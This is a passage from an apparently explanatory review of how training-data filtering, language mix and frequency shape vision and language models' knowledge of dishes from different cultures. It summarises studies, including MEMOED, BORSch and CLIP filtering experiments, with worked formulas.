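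Ten times as much data hardly changed the gap between rich and poor homes, which went from 29.8 to 30.4 points in the middle-sized model and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the largest. An increase of that size apparently helps rich and poor homes about equally if poor homes' share of the pictures stays the same.

Wang and colleagues also upsampled seven languages with little coverage (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu), which means they showed the model the same pairs more often. Together these languages had made up 0.8% of the data, and upsampling raised each to 1%. With the full collection, average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, and accuracy in the other languages fell by only 0.3 points. The model found the right Swahili caption for 34.2% of the pictures, up from 20.5%, but its score for Hindi stayed at 36.5%. Hindi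 had started with nearly six times Swahili's share, so upsampling increased its share much less.

Upsampling did little to improve object recognition. Accuracy on Dollar Street items stayed about the same, and accuracy on GeoDE's African objects fell from 93.5% to 92.5%. Geolocation improved by 4.5 points on GeoDE but fell by a point on Dollar Street. Repeating the existing Swahili captions seems to teach a model more Swahili without teaching it much more about what East African homes contain. If the same is true of dishes, a developer who wants a model to recognise ugali, a stiff maize porridge, needs new pictures of it rather than more repetitions of the old ones.

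### How a score filter chooses pictures

An English-only rule is easy to spot. Many developers also use a less visible filter, which relies on the judgement of an existing model. Web captions are often useless as descriptions: a photograph of soup may carry only a file name. To find the useful ones, a developer has CLIP or a similar model turn each picture into a list of numbers, u, and each caption into another, v. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists,

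s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The developer keeps the pairs above some threshold, or the top 20% or 30%, and discards the rest.

A low score may mean that the caption doesn't fit the picture, or that the scoring model can't reliably judge the match. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on English captions, so it may give a low score to an accurate caption in Swahili, or to an English caption that correctly names a dish that rarely appeared in its training data. In both cases the filter removes the kind of picture that would help the next model most, so gaps in one model's training data carry over to the next model's.

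Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, measured how much a caption's language affects whether its picture is selected for training. They used 128 million barely filtered pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting data. About a third of the captions were in English, but when they scored the pairs with a CLIP-style model built for filtering, English captions made up 58% of the top fifth. They then machine-translated every caption into English and scored the pairs again. Pairs originally in English now made up 43% of the top fifth, and about a third of the selected pictures were different, so selection had depended on the caption's language for millions of pairs.

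Even after translation, English is still overrepresented, at 43% rather than a third. English captions may describe their pictures better, the translations may be clumsy, or the scoring model may favour the pictures that tend to come with English text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of a geographical preference. It compared how often pairs from different websites passed a CLIP filter, using a smaller DataComp pool of 12.8 million pairs. When sites were sorted by country domain, such as ".ke" for Kenya, Western domains mostly had the highest pass rates and non-Western domains the lowest. Sorting sites by server location showed the same pattern. However, these comparisons don't separate language from geography, since a Kenyan site is also more likely to contain Swahili.

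Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same CLIP model, for the same number of steps, on the top 30% of pairs before and after translation. The translated selection raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for African pictures. When they kept the original selection of pictures and only translated the captions into one language, scores fell, with ImageNet accuracy dropping from 31.6% to 30.4%. The improvement must therefore have come from selecting different pairs.

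Nguyen and colleagues also kept the newly selected pictures but replaced their captions with machine-written descriptions. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, and accuracy for GeoDE's worst region fell from 70.9% to 69.6%. Apparently the captions people wrote matter as well as the pictures. They caution that their captioning program had itself seen little non-English material. This is a particular problem for food, since a program that doesn't know amala can only caption a photograph of it as some sort of dough or mash, which won't teach the next model what amala is.

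The rise for Africa is puzzling because African languages made up only a small fraction of the new selection, and the translation step mostly added captions from European languages. Nguyen and colleagues call the result unexpected. Some of the French and Portuguese captions may come from African countries where people use those languages. Greater variety may also help in general, because a model that has seen many kinds of stove is better prepared for an unfamiliar one. But variety of this kind would not help with dish names, since examples of Polish soups don't teach a model what a Kenyan soup is called.

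Machine translation also introduces errors. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the software misidentified a Romanian advertisement for a double bed as Catalan and translated it as "Bedroom floor", with the word for "double" becoming "married". Machine translation would probably handle dish names worse than furniture terms, since many dish names have no English equivalent.

### Whether the West has to lose

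Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ImageNet accuracy fell when they included non-English image-caption pairs in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that it rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, and the advantage persisted when they trained ten times longer. The amount of English data available may explain the difference. Google DeepMind had billions of English pairs, so each non-English pair replaced a usable English one. Nguyen and colleagues used the much smaller DataComp pool, where good English pairs ran out sooner and a well-captioned non-English image was more useful than a badly captioned English one.

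Model size seems to matter as well. In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on image-text pairs from around the world. Their largest model beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8 points on ImageNet. According to their *MetaCLIP 2* slides, non-English data lowered English scores in smaller models, and only the largest model avoided this. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues used a small model and it still gained. Together, the results suggest that a model can get better at recognising non-Western things without getting worse at recognising Western ones.

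### Why the filters looked harmless

Developers usually judge a filter by training a model on the data it keeps and checking a few standard scores, above all ImageNet. Wang and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead by training the same model on three sets of 5 billion pairs: English pairs chosen at random from their collection, English pairs with high CLIP scores, and pairs that passed their own filter, which they had trained on unfiltered web data. The accuracies below are from the end of training.

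| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Wang and colleagues' own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Dollar Street: naming the item | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Dollar Street: guessing the country | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |

The CLIP filter slightly improved results on ImageNet but lowered them by 10 points on geolocation and about 2 points each on household items and landmarks. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss these losses. Since both the random set and the CLIP-filtered set contain only English captions, the removal of other languages can't explain the losses. The filter must also have discarded useful material from the English-language web. People in Lagos and Manila write a good deal of the English-language web, but Wang and colleagues did not check where the discarded pictures came from.

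Their own filter gave the best score for household items but nearly halved the score for landmarks. Anyone who tested only the naming part of Dollar Street would have concluded that it was the best filter for the world's poor, which shows the risk of relying on any single test of cultural coverage.

A test in many languages can also miss the problem. Pouget and colleagues tried Crossmodal-3600, which has 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. When they used the English captions, or English translations of the others, their English and global models showed no significant difference. The pictures came from Open Images, where Shankar and colleagues had found so many American photographs. Pouget and colleagues judged that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.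 The test pictures came from the same sort of source as the training data, so the test had the same gaps.

Dollar Street has a milder version of this fault. For the naming test, these teams use only the 96 Dollar Street topics that correspond to ImageNet categories. The test can therefore measure whether a model recognises a Burundian stove as a stove, but it excludes objects with no counterpart in ImageNet.

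### From stoves and towers to dishes

These experiments show that data filters and the amount of training data affect how well a model handles objects and places. Their main weakness as evidence about food is that applying these findings to dishes is an inference.

Landmarks gained the most when Pouget and colleagues removed the English filter. Dishes might benefit in a similar way, because a model can learn the names of most dishes, like those of cathedrals, only from examples. If so, the gain for dishes could be larger than the 1.4 points for household items. But a landmark looks much the same in every photograph, and crowds of visitors photograph it. A home-cooked stew varies from kitchen to kitchen and may look nearly identical to a different stew from the next country, so a model might need many more pictures to learn it.

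The closest thing to a direct test comes from Japan. In *WAON*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of SigLIP 2, a model already trained on web data in 109 languages, on different sets of pictures with Japanese captions. One set, which they built themselves, has 155 million image-caption pairs from Japanese web pages. Another has 1.45 billion pairs from the English part of Re-LAION, with the captions machine-translated into Japanese. They trained all the copies for the same number of steps.

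They tested the copies on Recruit, a set of 7,654 pictures in 161 Japanese categories, most of which are food. The original model scored 77.0%. Training on Japanese web pages raised this to 83.3%, and training on the translated English data lowered it to 67.4%. On ImageNet with Japanese labels, the translated data did better, scoring 51.7% against 49.6% for the Japanese pages. A developer relying on ImageNet, the standard test, would again have chosen the wrong dataset, since the translated data did worse on Recruit.

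A third copy, trained on another set of Japanese web pages from Re-LAION, scored 81.7% on Recruit. Because the three sets differ in size and filtering, Sugiura and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, applying the same filter to each set and using 10 million random pairs from each. Models trained on the two Japanese sets scored 79.6% and 80.1% on Recruit, and the model trained on the translated set scored 72.9%. They repeated the comparison with OpenAI's original CLIP, which started at 10.9% because it barely works in Japanese. It reached 60.2% and 54.8% when trained on the Japanese sets and 35.0% when trained on the translated one.

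The reason may be how often the captions mention each category. The translated set mentioned 157 of the 161 categories at least once, but the typical category appeared in only 215 of its captions, compared with 1,226 in the team's own Japanese set. Sugiura and colleagues note that the pictures in the translated set also showed Western settings more often, so frequency may not be the only cause.

This result agrees with that of Nguyen and colleagues, even though translated data was the better choice in their experiment. Translating Japanese captions into English keeps the Japanese pictures, while translating English captions into Japanese keeps the Western ones. In both experiments the models did better with material that came from a wider range of places, or from the place in question, and the language of the final caption mattered less.

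The Japanese experiment doesn't show how much of the 6.3-point gain came from dishes, because Recruit gives one score for all its categories. It shows that more Japanese data helps an existing model, but doesn't quite show that a lack of it caused the original errors. Japan is also an unusually easy case, because Japanese is the second most common language after English in Wang and colleagues' collection, with 8.8% of the pages. A developer trying to do the same for Cameroonian food would not find 155 million captioned pictures from Cameroon.

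It is also unclear how far these results apply to chatbots and image generators. Wang and colleagues built the image-processing parts of their models into PaliGemma, a model that writes answers to questions about pictures, and found no consistent benefit from the larger datasets. Most of the tasks they used, such as reading charts and answering questions about satellite images, had little to do with culture, so a gain in recognising dishes could have gone unnoticed. None of these teams trained a text-to-image model.

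A direct test would be to add or remove pictures of a few dozen dishes in a training set, retrain the model, and see whether accuracy changes only for those dishes. Cost deterred Verma and colleagues from retraining image generators, but retraining a small recognition model would cost far less. Each of Nguyen and colleagues' standard training runs took about eight hours on eight graphics processors, which many university departments could afford.

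## Tracing a model's answers to its training text

Because retraining a large model is expensive, many researchers study a finished model instead. They search its training data for an item, such as a dish, count how often it appears, and compare the count with how well the model handles it. Unlike controlled training runs, this method finds only correlations, but it can cover thousands of items at once.

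### Frequency and accuracy in image models

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five public collections of captioned pictures, the largest of which has 400 million. They took the concepts from 27 existing tests, including Food-101, and compared the counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

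They searched the captions and the pictures separately. They reduced each word in the captions to its dictionary form and built an index of which captions contain it. For names of several words, they kept the captions that contained every word. They used an image-tagging program to check each picture for every concept. They counted a pair for a concept only if both the caption and the picture matched it. This matters because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

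The method probably works less well for rare dishes. A search for "groundnut soup" also finds captions about a soup with groundnuts on the side, and a tagging program trained on few pictures of the dish may fail to recognise it.

Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f,

where f is the number of matching pairs and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore goes with the same gain in accuracy. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that the gain is 10 points:

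| Training pictures of the dish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 80% |

A rare dish with 100 pictures would need 99,900 more to match a common dish with 100,000. The first 900 would add 10 points, as much as the last 90,000. But the rare dish would need only about 3,200 pictures in total, or 3% of what the common dish has, to close half the gap.

The formula also implies that the gap between two dishes, b log₁₀(f₁/f₂), depends only on the ratio of their frequencies. If a developer collects ten times as many pictures of everything, both dishes gain 10 points and the gap stays at 30. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that ten times as much data hardly changed the gap between rich and poor homes.

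Models might also score worse on rare concepts because those concepts are less likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. The model was less accurate, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the concept's frequency.

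Rare things may also be harder to tell apart. The tropical kingbird, one of the rarest concepts on their list, looks much like other kingbirds. But the same pattern appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts from the web's, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. They judged image generators mainly by an automatic score of how attractive the pictures were, which is a poor guide to whether a picture shows the right dish. Human ratings and scores for how well the pictures fit the prompt showed similar trends.

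### Dinner suggestions for 110 cultures

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study tracing a language model's answers about food to its training text. The model is OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its developers have published its training text, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens called Dolma. The study's method, MEMOED, tests whether the corpus associates a food with a particular culture.

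The researchers gave the model an unfinished prompt, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat", and let it continue. They collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, 100 each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor". A second language model picked out 2,370 distinct food terms from the completions.

For each food and culture, they then looked at every training document that contains the food. They first calculated the document's signal-to-noise ratio:

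d = log₂ [n_C / (n_other + ε)],

where n_C is the number of times the document names the culture (as a country or a nationality), n_other is the number of times it names any other culture, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means that the culture has as many mentions as all the others combined, and −1 means that it has half as many.

A document counts as evidence for the tie in either of two cases:

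- d is at least 0, and the food and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is as much text as OLMo-7B can take in at once.
- d is between −1 and 0, and the food and the culture are no more than two sentences apart.

For example, an article that names Malaysia six times, Indonesia three times and Thailand once has d = log₂(6/4) = 0.58 for Malaysia. It counts if the dish appears within 2,048 tokens of a mention of Malaysia. If the article names Malaysia three times and other countries five times, d is −0.74, and the dish has to appear within two sentences of a mention. If it names Malaysia twice and other countries five times, d is −1.32 and the article doesn't count.

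The contribution score is the number of documents that count as evidence divided by the number that mention the food. Li and colleagues calculated it for each culture for which the model had named the food, then converted each score to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. If a culture's z-score is at least 2.6, they call the food "memorised" for that culture.

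Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model names nasi lemak, a Malaysian dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, for ten cultures. The contribution score is 0.30 for Malaysia, 0.12 for Indonesia and 0.01 for each of the other eight.

1. The average is (0.30 + 0.12 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.05.
2. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.25² + 0.07² + 8 × 0.04² = 0.0802.
3. The standard deviation is √(0.0802 / 10) = 0.0896.
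4. The z-score is 0.25 / 0.0896 = 2.79 for Malaysia and 0.07 / 0.0896 = 0.78 for Indonesia.

Nasi lemak is therefore memorised for Malaysia but not for Indonesia, even though Indonesia's score is twelve times that of the remaining countries.

When the model names a food for five cultures or fewer, z-scores are unstable, so Li and colleagues instead assign the food to the culture with the highest contribution score, as long as that score is above 1/110.

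They sort the links between foods and cultures into four types:

| Type of association | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The training text ties the food to this culture in particular | Miso soup for Japan |
| Diffuse | The model names the food for at least 55 cultures, and the text ties it to none of them | Chicken, rice, meat |
| Cross-culture generalisation | The food is memorised for one culture, but the model names it for another | Biryani, memorised for India, named for Pakistan |
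| Weak-association generalisation | A vaguer term that the model may have derived from a more specific food or a diffuse one | "Grilled chicken", from Indonesian ayam goreng |

The evidence is least convincing for the weak associations. Li and colleagues asked a version of OLMo to define each memorised dish, then matched leftover terms to words in the definitions. This links "grilled chicken" to ayam goreng, which is fried chicken, but a model could have learned "grilled chicken" from almost any cookery page.

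### Common foods crowd out specific dishes

Only 98 of the 2,370 food terms were diffuse, but they accounted for 79.2% of the responses. Memorised dishes made up 46% of the terms but, on average, only 4.1% of the responses. Another 11% of responses contained dishes memorised for a different culture, and about 5% contained weak associations. OLMo-7B could produce many specific dishes for the cultures its training text links them to, but it rarely did. Studies of AI-written recipes find a similar drift towards common ingredients.

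"Chicken" is a reasonable guess at a neighbour's dinner, so these responses are mostly flattening rather than errors. Li and colleagues treat memorised dishes as the desirable answer, but a model that answered "tacos" for every Mexican neighbour would score very well on this measure, and many people would call that a stereotype.

The share of responses with memorised dishes ranged from 0% for Trinidad to 42.2% for Mexico, with nearly 30% for India and 11.5% for China. The ranking did not follow a simple division between Western and non-Western cuisines. The five highest were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria, while South Africa was among the five lowest. Neither the United States nor any European country was in the top five, perhaps because the model names many familiar American and European foods for everyone.

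How often a culture appears in the corpus predicted the results better. The rank correlation between the number of documents that mention a culture and the number of its memorised dishes was 0.67. The model also named other cultures' dishes more often for cultures with fewer documents about food (a correlation of −0.52), and it drew those dishes more often from cultures with more such documents (0.72). This resembles the overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues produced in their experiments.

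Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a newer version of OLMo-7B and found a correlation of 0.83, but across only ten cultures. They also asked 257 people, born in eight of the cultures and living in the United States, which foods and clothing belonged to their culture. Their answers agreed with MEMOED's at 0.85 for clothing but only 0.67 for food, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

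Some of the disagreement is expected, because the method measures what the text associates with a culture, not what its people eat. For example, Pakistanis eat biryani too, so the model's answer for Pakistan is correct even though MEMOED classes biryani as borrowed from India.

### A threshold that some dishes cannot reach

The threshold of 2.6 causes a problem when the model names a food for only a few cultures. The highest possible z-score occurs when one culture has all the evidence and the rest have none. If that culture's score is 1 and the other n − 1 scores are 0, the average is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n, so

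z_max = (1 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1).

Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the maximum slightly lower, (n − 1)/√n.

| Cultures for which the model names the food | Highest z, dividing by n | Highest z, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.24 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 2.67 |

A food named for six or seven cultures can therefore never count as memorised, however strong the evidence. A food named for eight can barely pass, and only if the standard deviation uses n and the other seven scores are almost identical. With five cultures, the simpler rule applies, and the food needs only the highest score and a little evidence. Adding a sixth culture to the model's answers can therefore disqualify a dish that would have counted as memorised with five.

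Dishes shared by several cultures are less likely to count as memorised. If a model names a dish for n cultures, and k of them share the evidence equally while the others have none, the highest z-score is √((n − k)/k). A dish that the text ties equally to two countries therefore counts as memorised for them only if the model names it for at least 16 cultures. For three countries, the minimum is 24. Jollof rice, for example, could easily fail to count as memorised for any culture.

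The main correlation holds despite this flaw. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 2, which a food named for six cultures can reach, the correlation for food was 0.69. The percentages for individual countries are less reliable, since some of their dishes may be in the wrong category.

The correlation of 0.67 also results partly from how memorisation is defined. A dish counts as memorised only if enough documents mention the culture prominently, so dishes from a culture that rarely appears in the corpus are less likely to qualify, whatever the model has learned. Dishes unique to that culture can still qualify, because the contribution score is a share of each dish's own documents, but a dish it shares with a better-documented neighbour will usually be attributed to the neighbour. Li and colleagues have shown that the model's answers follow the text, but a more independent test would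 first score the answers without using the corpus.

### Dishes in Russian and Ukrainian

Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) built BORSch, a dataset of 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian, for *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* They tested models on the dishes, then looked in web text for explanations of the results.

They began with Wikidata, which gave them 676 dishes in Russian and 415 in Ukrainian, fewer than a fifth of them from post-Soviet countries. To find more, they searched mC4, a public collection of web text from 2019, for phrases that often come before a dish's name, such as "how to cook". They extracted the words that followed these phrases, had people pick out the real dishes, and used the new dishes to find more phrases.

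WorldCuisines includes only 20.8% of the Russian and Ukrainian dishes in BORSch. Many of the others appear in mC4, the kind of text developers train models on. This weakens the inference by Magomere and colleagues that dishes missing from WorldCuisines are probably missing from training data too.

Annotators researched where each dish came from and gave more than one country to 20% of the Russian dishes and 27% of the Ukrainian ones. Lavrouk and colleagues then translated names to get 433 post-Soviet dishes with names in both languages, and asked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2 where each dish came from. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct set of countries:

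J = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|,

where P is the set of countries the model named and T is the correct set. If a dish comes from Ukraine and Belarus and the model says Ukraine and Russia, one country out of three matches and the score is 1/3.

The models had trouble with dishes from the Caucasus and Central Asia, and they named Russia and Ukraine too often as the country of origin. For dishes that come from both countries, they tended to name Russia when the question was in Russian and Ukraine when it was in Ukrainian. When asked in Russian about kivirma, a pastry from the Gagauz region of Moldova, several popular chatbots each named a different post-Soviet country, and all were wrong.

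The wording of the questions may have exaggerated this bias. Lavrouk and colleagues used five versions of the question in each language. Two of the Russian versions and three of the Ukrainian ones ask where people serve, cook or eat the dish, or where it is popular. Russians eat plenty of Georgian food, so "Russia" can be a correct answer to such a question and still lower the model's score.

In a harder test, the models had to name a dish from photographs. Lavrouk and colleagues accepted a name with one wrong letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the countries.

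| Origin of the dish | Llama, in Russian | Llama, in Ukrainian | Qwen, in Russian | Qwen, in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Ukraine | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Moldova | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Georgia | 17 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| Tajikistan | 22 | 18 | 14 | 14 |

The scores are low everywhere, and their ranking doesn't match how often each country's food is likely to appear in the training text. Llama named Tajik dishes about twice as often as Russian ones, although Russian-language text surely contains more about Russian food than Tajik food. However, the Tajik figure is based on few dishes, and some Russian dishes may look alike.

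To explain the answers about origin, Lavrouk and colleagues counted the mC4 documents that mention each dish together with each country. Their two measures were the number of documents that mention a dish with a correct country, and that number as a share of all documents that mention the dish with any country. If a Moldovan dish appears with Moldova in 200 documents and only with other countries in 800, the share is 20%.

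Scores rose with both measures, and more steeply with the share. Lavrouk and colleagues conclude that it's especially important for a dish not to appear often with the wrong countries. That is plausible and agrees with the overshadowing experiments, but the two measures have different scales, so the steeper line doesn't prove that the share matters more. If the conclusion is right, a developer could improve answers by removing misleading text as well as by adding new text.

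They also read 400 sentences in each language that mentioned a dish alongside the wrong country. Many of the Russian and Ukrainian sentences resulted from errors in extracting text from web pages, but few of the English ones did. Other mismatches came from words with two meanings, unrelated mentions of places, or false statements about where a dish originated. A model can therefore learn to link a dish to the wrong country even when a language has plenty of text about it.

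Spelling also affects how well the models answer. Many Ukrainians mix Russian words into their Ukrainian, and 41% of the mentions of BORSch dishes in the Ukrainian part of mC4 used the Russian name. In the Russian part, only 17% used the Ukrainian name. The models did worst on questions in Ukrainian about dishes whose Russian and Ukrainian names were about equally common in the Ukrainian text. They did better when one name was clearly more common, even if it was the Russian one.

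Lavrouk and colleagues tested whether a model that can identify where a dish comes from can also describe what it looks like. They asked the model to describe the dish without naming it, translated the description into English, generated an image from it, and measured how closely the image resembled real photographs of the dish. These scores correlated strongly with human ratings of the descriptions (0.78 to 0.82). Descriptions in Russian scored higher than those in Ukrainian, even for Ukrainian dishes.

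One model described echpochmak, a Tatar pie whose name means "triangle", as a crescent. When asked about a salad whose name means "little fox", a model described a fox sculpture with spring onion legs and olive eyes. It apparently based this description on the name, as one would expect if it had no information about the dish.

Description scores correlated only weakly with scores for naming the country of origin, with rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.21. A model can connect a dish with the right country because the two names often appear together, without knowing what is in the dish. Training text that helps a model answer one kind of question may therefore not help it much with another.

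### What a frequency count stands for

A dish's fame can affect a model only through the model's training data. But famous dishes also tend to have clearer photographs and more consistent spelling, so a high count may reflect better data as well as more of it.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate an item's frequency in training text from its popularity. The researchers counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in all 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for OLMo 3, a newer open model. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.76 with views of each item's Wikipedia page. When the researchers asked the larger of two OLMo models which of two items was more popular, its rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts.

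Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the model's judgements follow its training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia. They don't quite establish this, because they compare the counts with both the judgements and the Wikipedia page views, but don't compare the judgements with the page views. The correlation between judgements and counts was only 0.31 among the rarest items, so counts are the weakest guide in the range where most neglected dishes would fall.

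Models don't always do better on more frequent names, either. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, gave models passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out names, such as those of dishes or places. The models did best on Arab names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in mC4. They did worse on very rare names and, especially in Arabic, on names that appeared more than a million times.

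The reason is that many very common dish names are also ordinary words. The name of the Arab dish makloube also means "flipped", so a search for it counts every use of the adjective. Counting a word is therefore not the same as counting a dish, and the error varies between languages, though "lasagna" has only one meaning in either. The result doesn't show that more text about makloube would do harm.

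The cultural gap also varied between models. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 identified 84.1% of Arab dishes and 84.7% of Western ones. XLM-R, an older and much smaller model, scored about 64 on Arab dishes and 74 on Western ones in a similar task.

Larger models may need fewer examples. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They summarised the results as

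quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, α, β and γ are constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold larger Llama model gained about 0.22, while a topic with ten times as many published works gained about 0.08. By that measure, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as making the topic 600 times more common.

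Smith and colleagues used the number of published works to estimate the amount of training text, and their findings about academic topics may not apply to dishes. Still, their result suggests that OLMo-7B, which is very small by 2026 standards, falls back on chicken and rice more often than a leading model would. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, which suggests the opposite. Both findings can be true if larger models store more rare facts but still give the common answer when a prompt resembles a more familiar one.

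### Newer tracing tools and closed data

Counting mentions in the training data shows how many chances a model had to learn something, but not which documents shaped a particular answer. OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), comes somewhat closer to identifying those documents. It finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Someone who gets a wrong answer about amala could use it to look for a web page with the same mistake.

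Searching for exact matches can miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this method on code with renamed variables and found that it worked poorly on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. An alternative spelling of a dish's name would interrupt a match in the same way. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from that document, since the same words may appear in thousands of others.

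Influence functions instead estimate how much an answer would change if a given training example had more or less weight, without retraining the model. In principle, this can show whether the example affected the answer, which counting cannot. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete picture, and that people could choose whichever method supports their claim.

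Tracing also has to cover the training stages after pretraining. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural content, including food, in datasets from different stages. They found cultural content in 65% of the pretraining documents they sampled, 12% of the prompts in a set for teaching models to follow instructions, and under 1% of those in a set for teaching reasoning. Small languages had as much space in the pretraining sample as most large ones, so 65% is not the share in the whole collection, but the later sets clearly contain much less. Li and colleagues tested OLMo-7B before any instruction or reasoning training, so their results may not describe a finished chatbot.

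The later stages of training may matter more for answers in languages other than English. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a larger OLMo model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining, while for answers in other languages a larger share came from later stages. If answers about food follow the same pattern, searching only the pretraining text would miss a larger share of the matching documents for an answer in Swahili than for one in English.

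Outsiders can't trace most leading models' answers to their training text, because the developers don't publish it. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) notes that the details of GPT-4's training data are not public and that the mix of languages in Mistral's is unknown. For this reason, Mozafari and colleagues included only OLMo. Naous and Xu, and Lavrouk and colleagues, searched mC4 as a substitute for the training data of Llama and Qwen.

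A substitute dataset can be a fair guide to what is common. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four image collections were strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97), even though their builders had used very different methods. A substitute is less reliable for rare dishes, because a dish that appears five times in one crawl might appear fifty times, or never, in another. Developers of closed models could settle many of these questions by searching their own training text for a list of dishes and publishing the counts, without releasing the text.

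## Tests of dish recognition and food knowledge across countries

The comparison requires both a count of how often a dish appears in training text and a score for how well a model handles the dish. The score depends heavily on the design of the test.

### How a test is built

Most test builders take their dishes from an existing source such as Wikipedia or Wikidata, but a few ask people to contribute dishes and photographs from their own lives. The builders then decide whether to ask for a dish's name, its country or its ingredients. Questions can be open-ended, so that the model has to produce the answer itself, or multiple-choice, with the correct answer listed among several wrong options called distractors.

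The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends largely on the wrong options. A photograph of ugali is easy to identify if the other options are pizza, sushi and tacos, and much harder if they are other stiff porridges. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, includes a cuisine test whose wrong options are based on common confusions, such as related dishes or dishes from the wrong region.

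A wrong answer to a question in Yoruba may come from a poor grasp of Yoruba rather than poor knowledge of the dish, so some test builders ask the same questions in several languages. They also split the scores by country or region, which often leaves very small groups of questions. If a model gets half of a country's 20 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

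In a multiple-choice test with m options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 1/m of the questions right. Chance-corrected accuracy removes these lucky guesses:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the measured accuracy and c = 1/m is the chance level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 questions about Kenyan dishes with four options each, and a model knows 40 of the answers. It guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right, so its accuracy is 55%. The formula corrects this to (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, the share of answers it knows. If the model scores 85% on Italian dishes, its corrected score is 80%. It therefore knows half as large a share of the answers about Kenyan dishes as about Italian ones, although its raw Kenyan score is about two-thirds of its Italian score.

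The formula assumes that a model either recognises the dish or picks at random from all the options. A model that recognises none of the dishes but can always rule out two wrong options out of four would get half the questions right, for a corrected score of 33%.

### Two earlier tests

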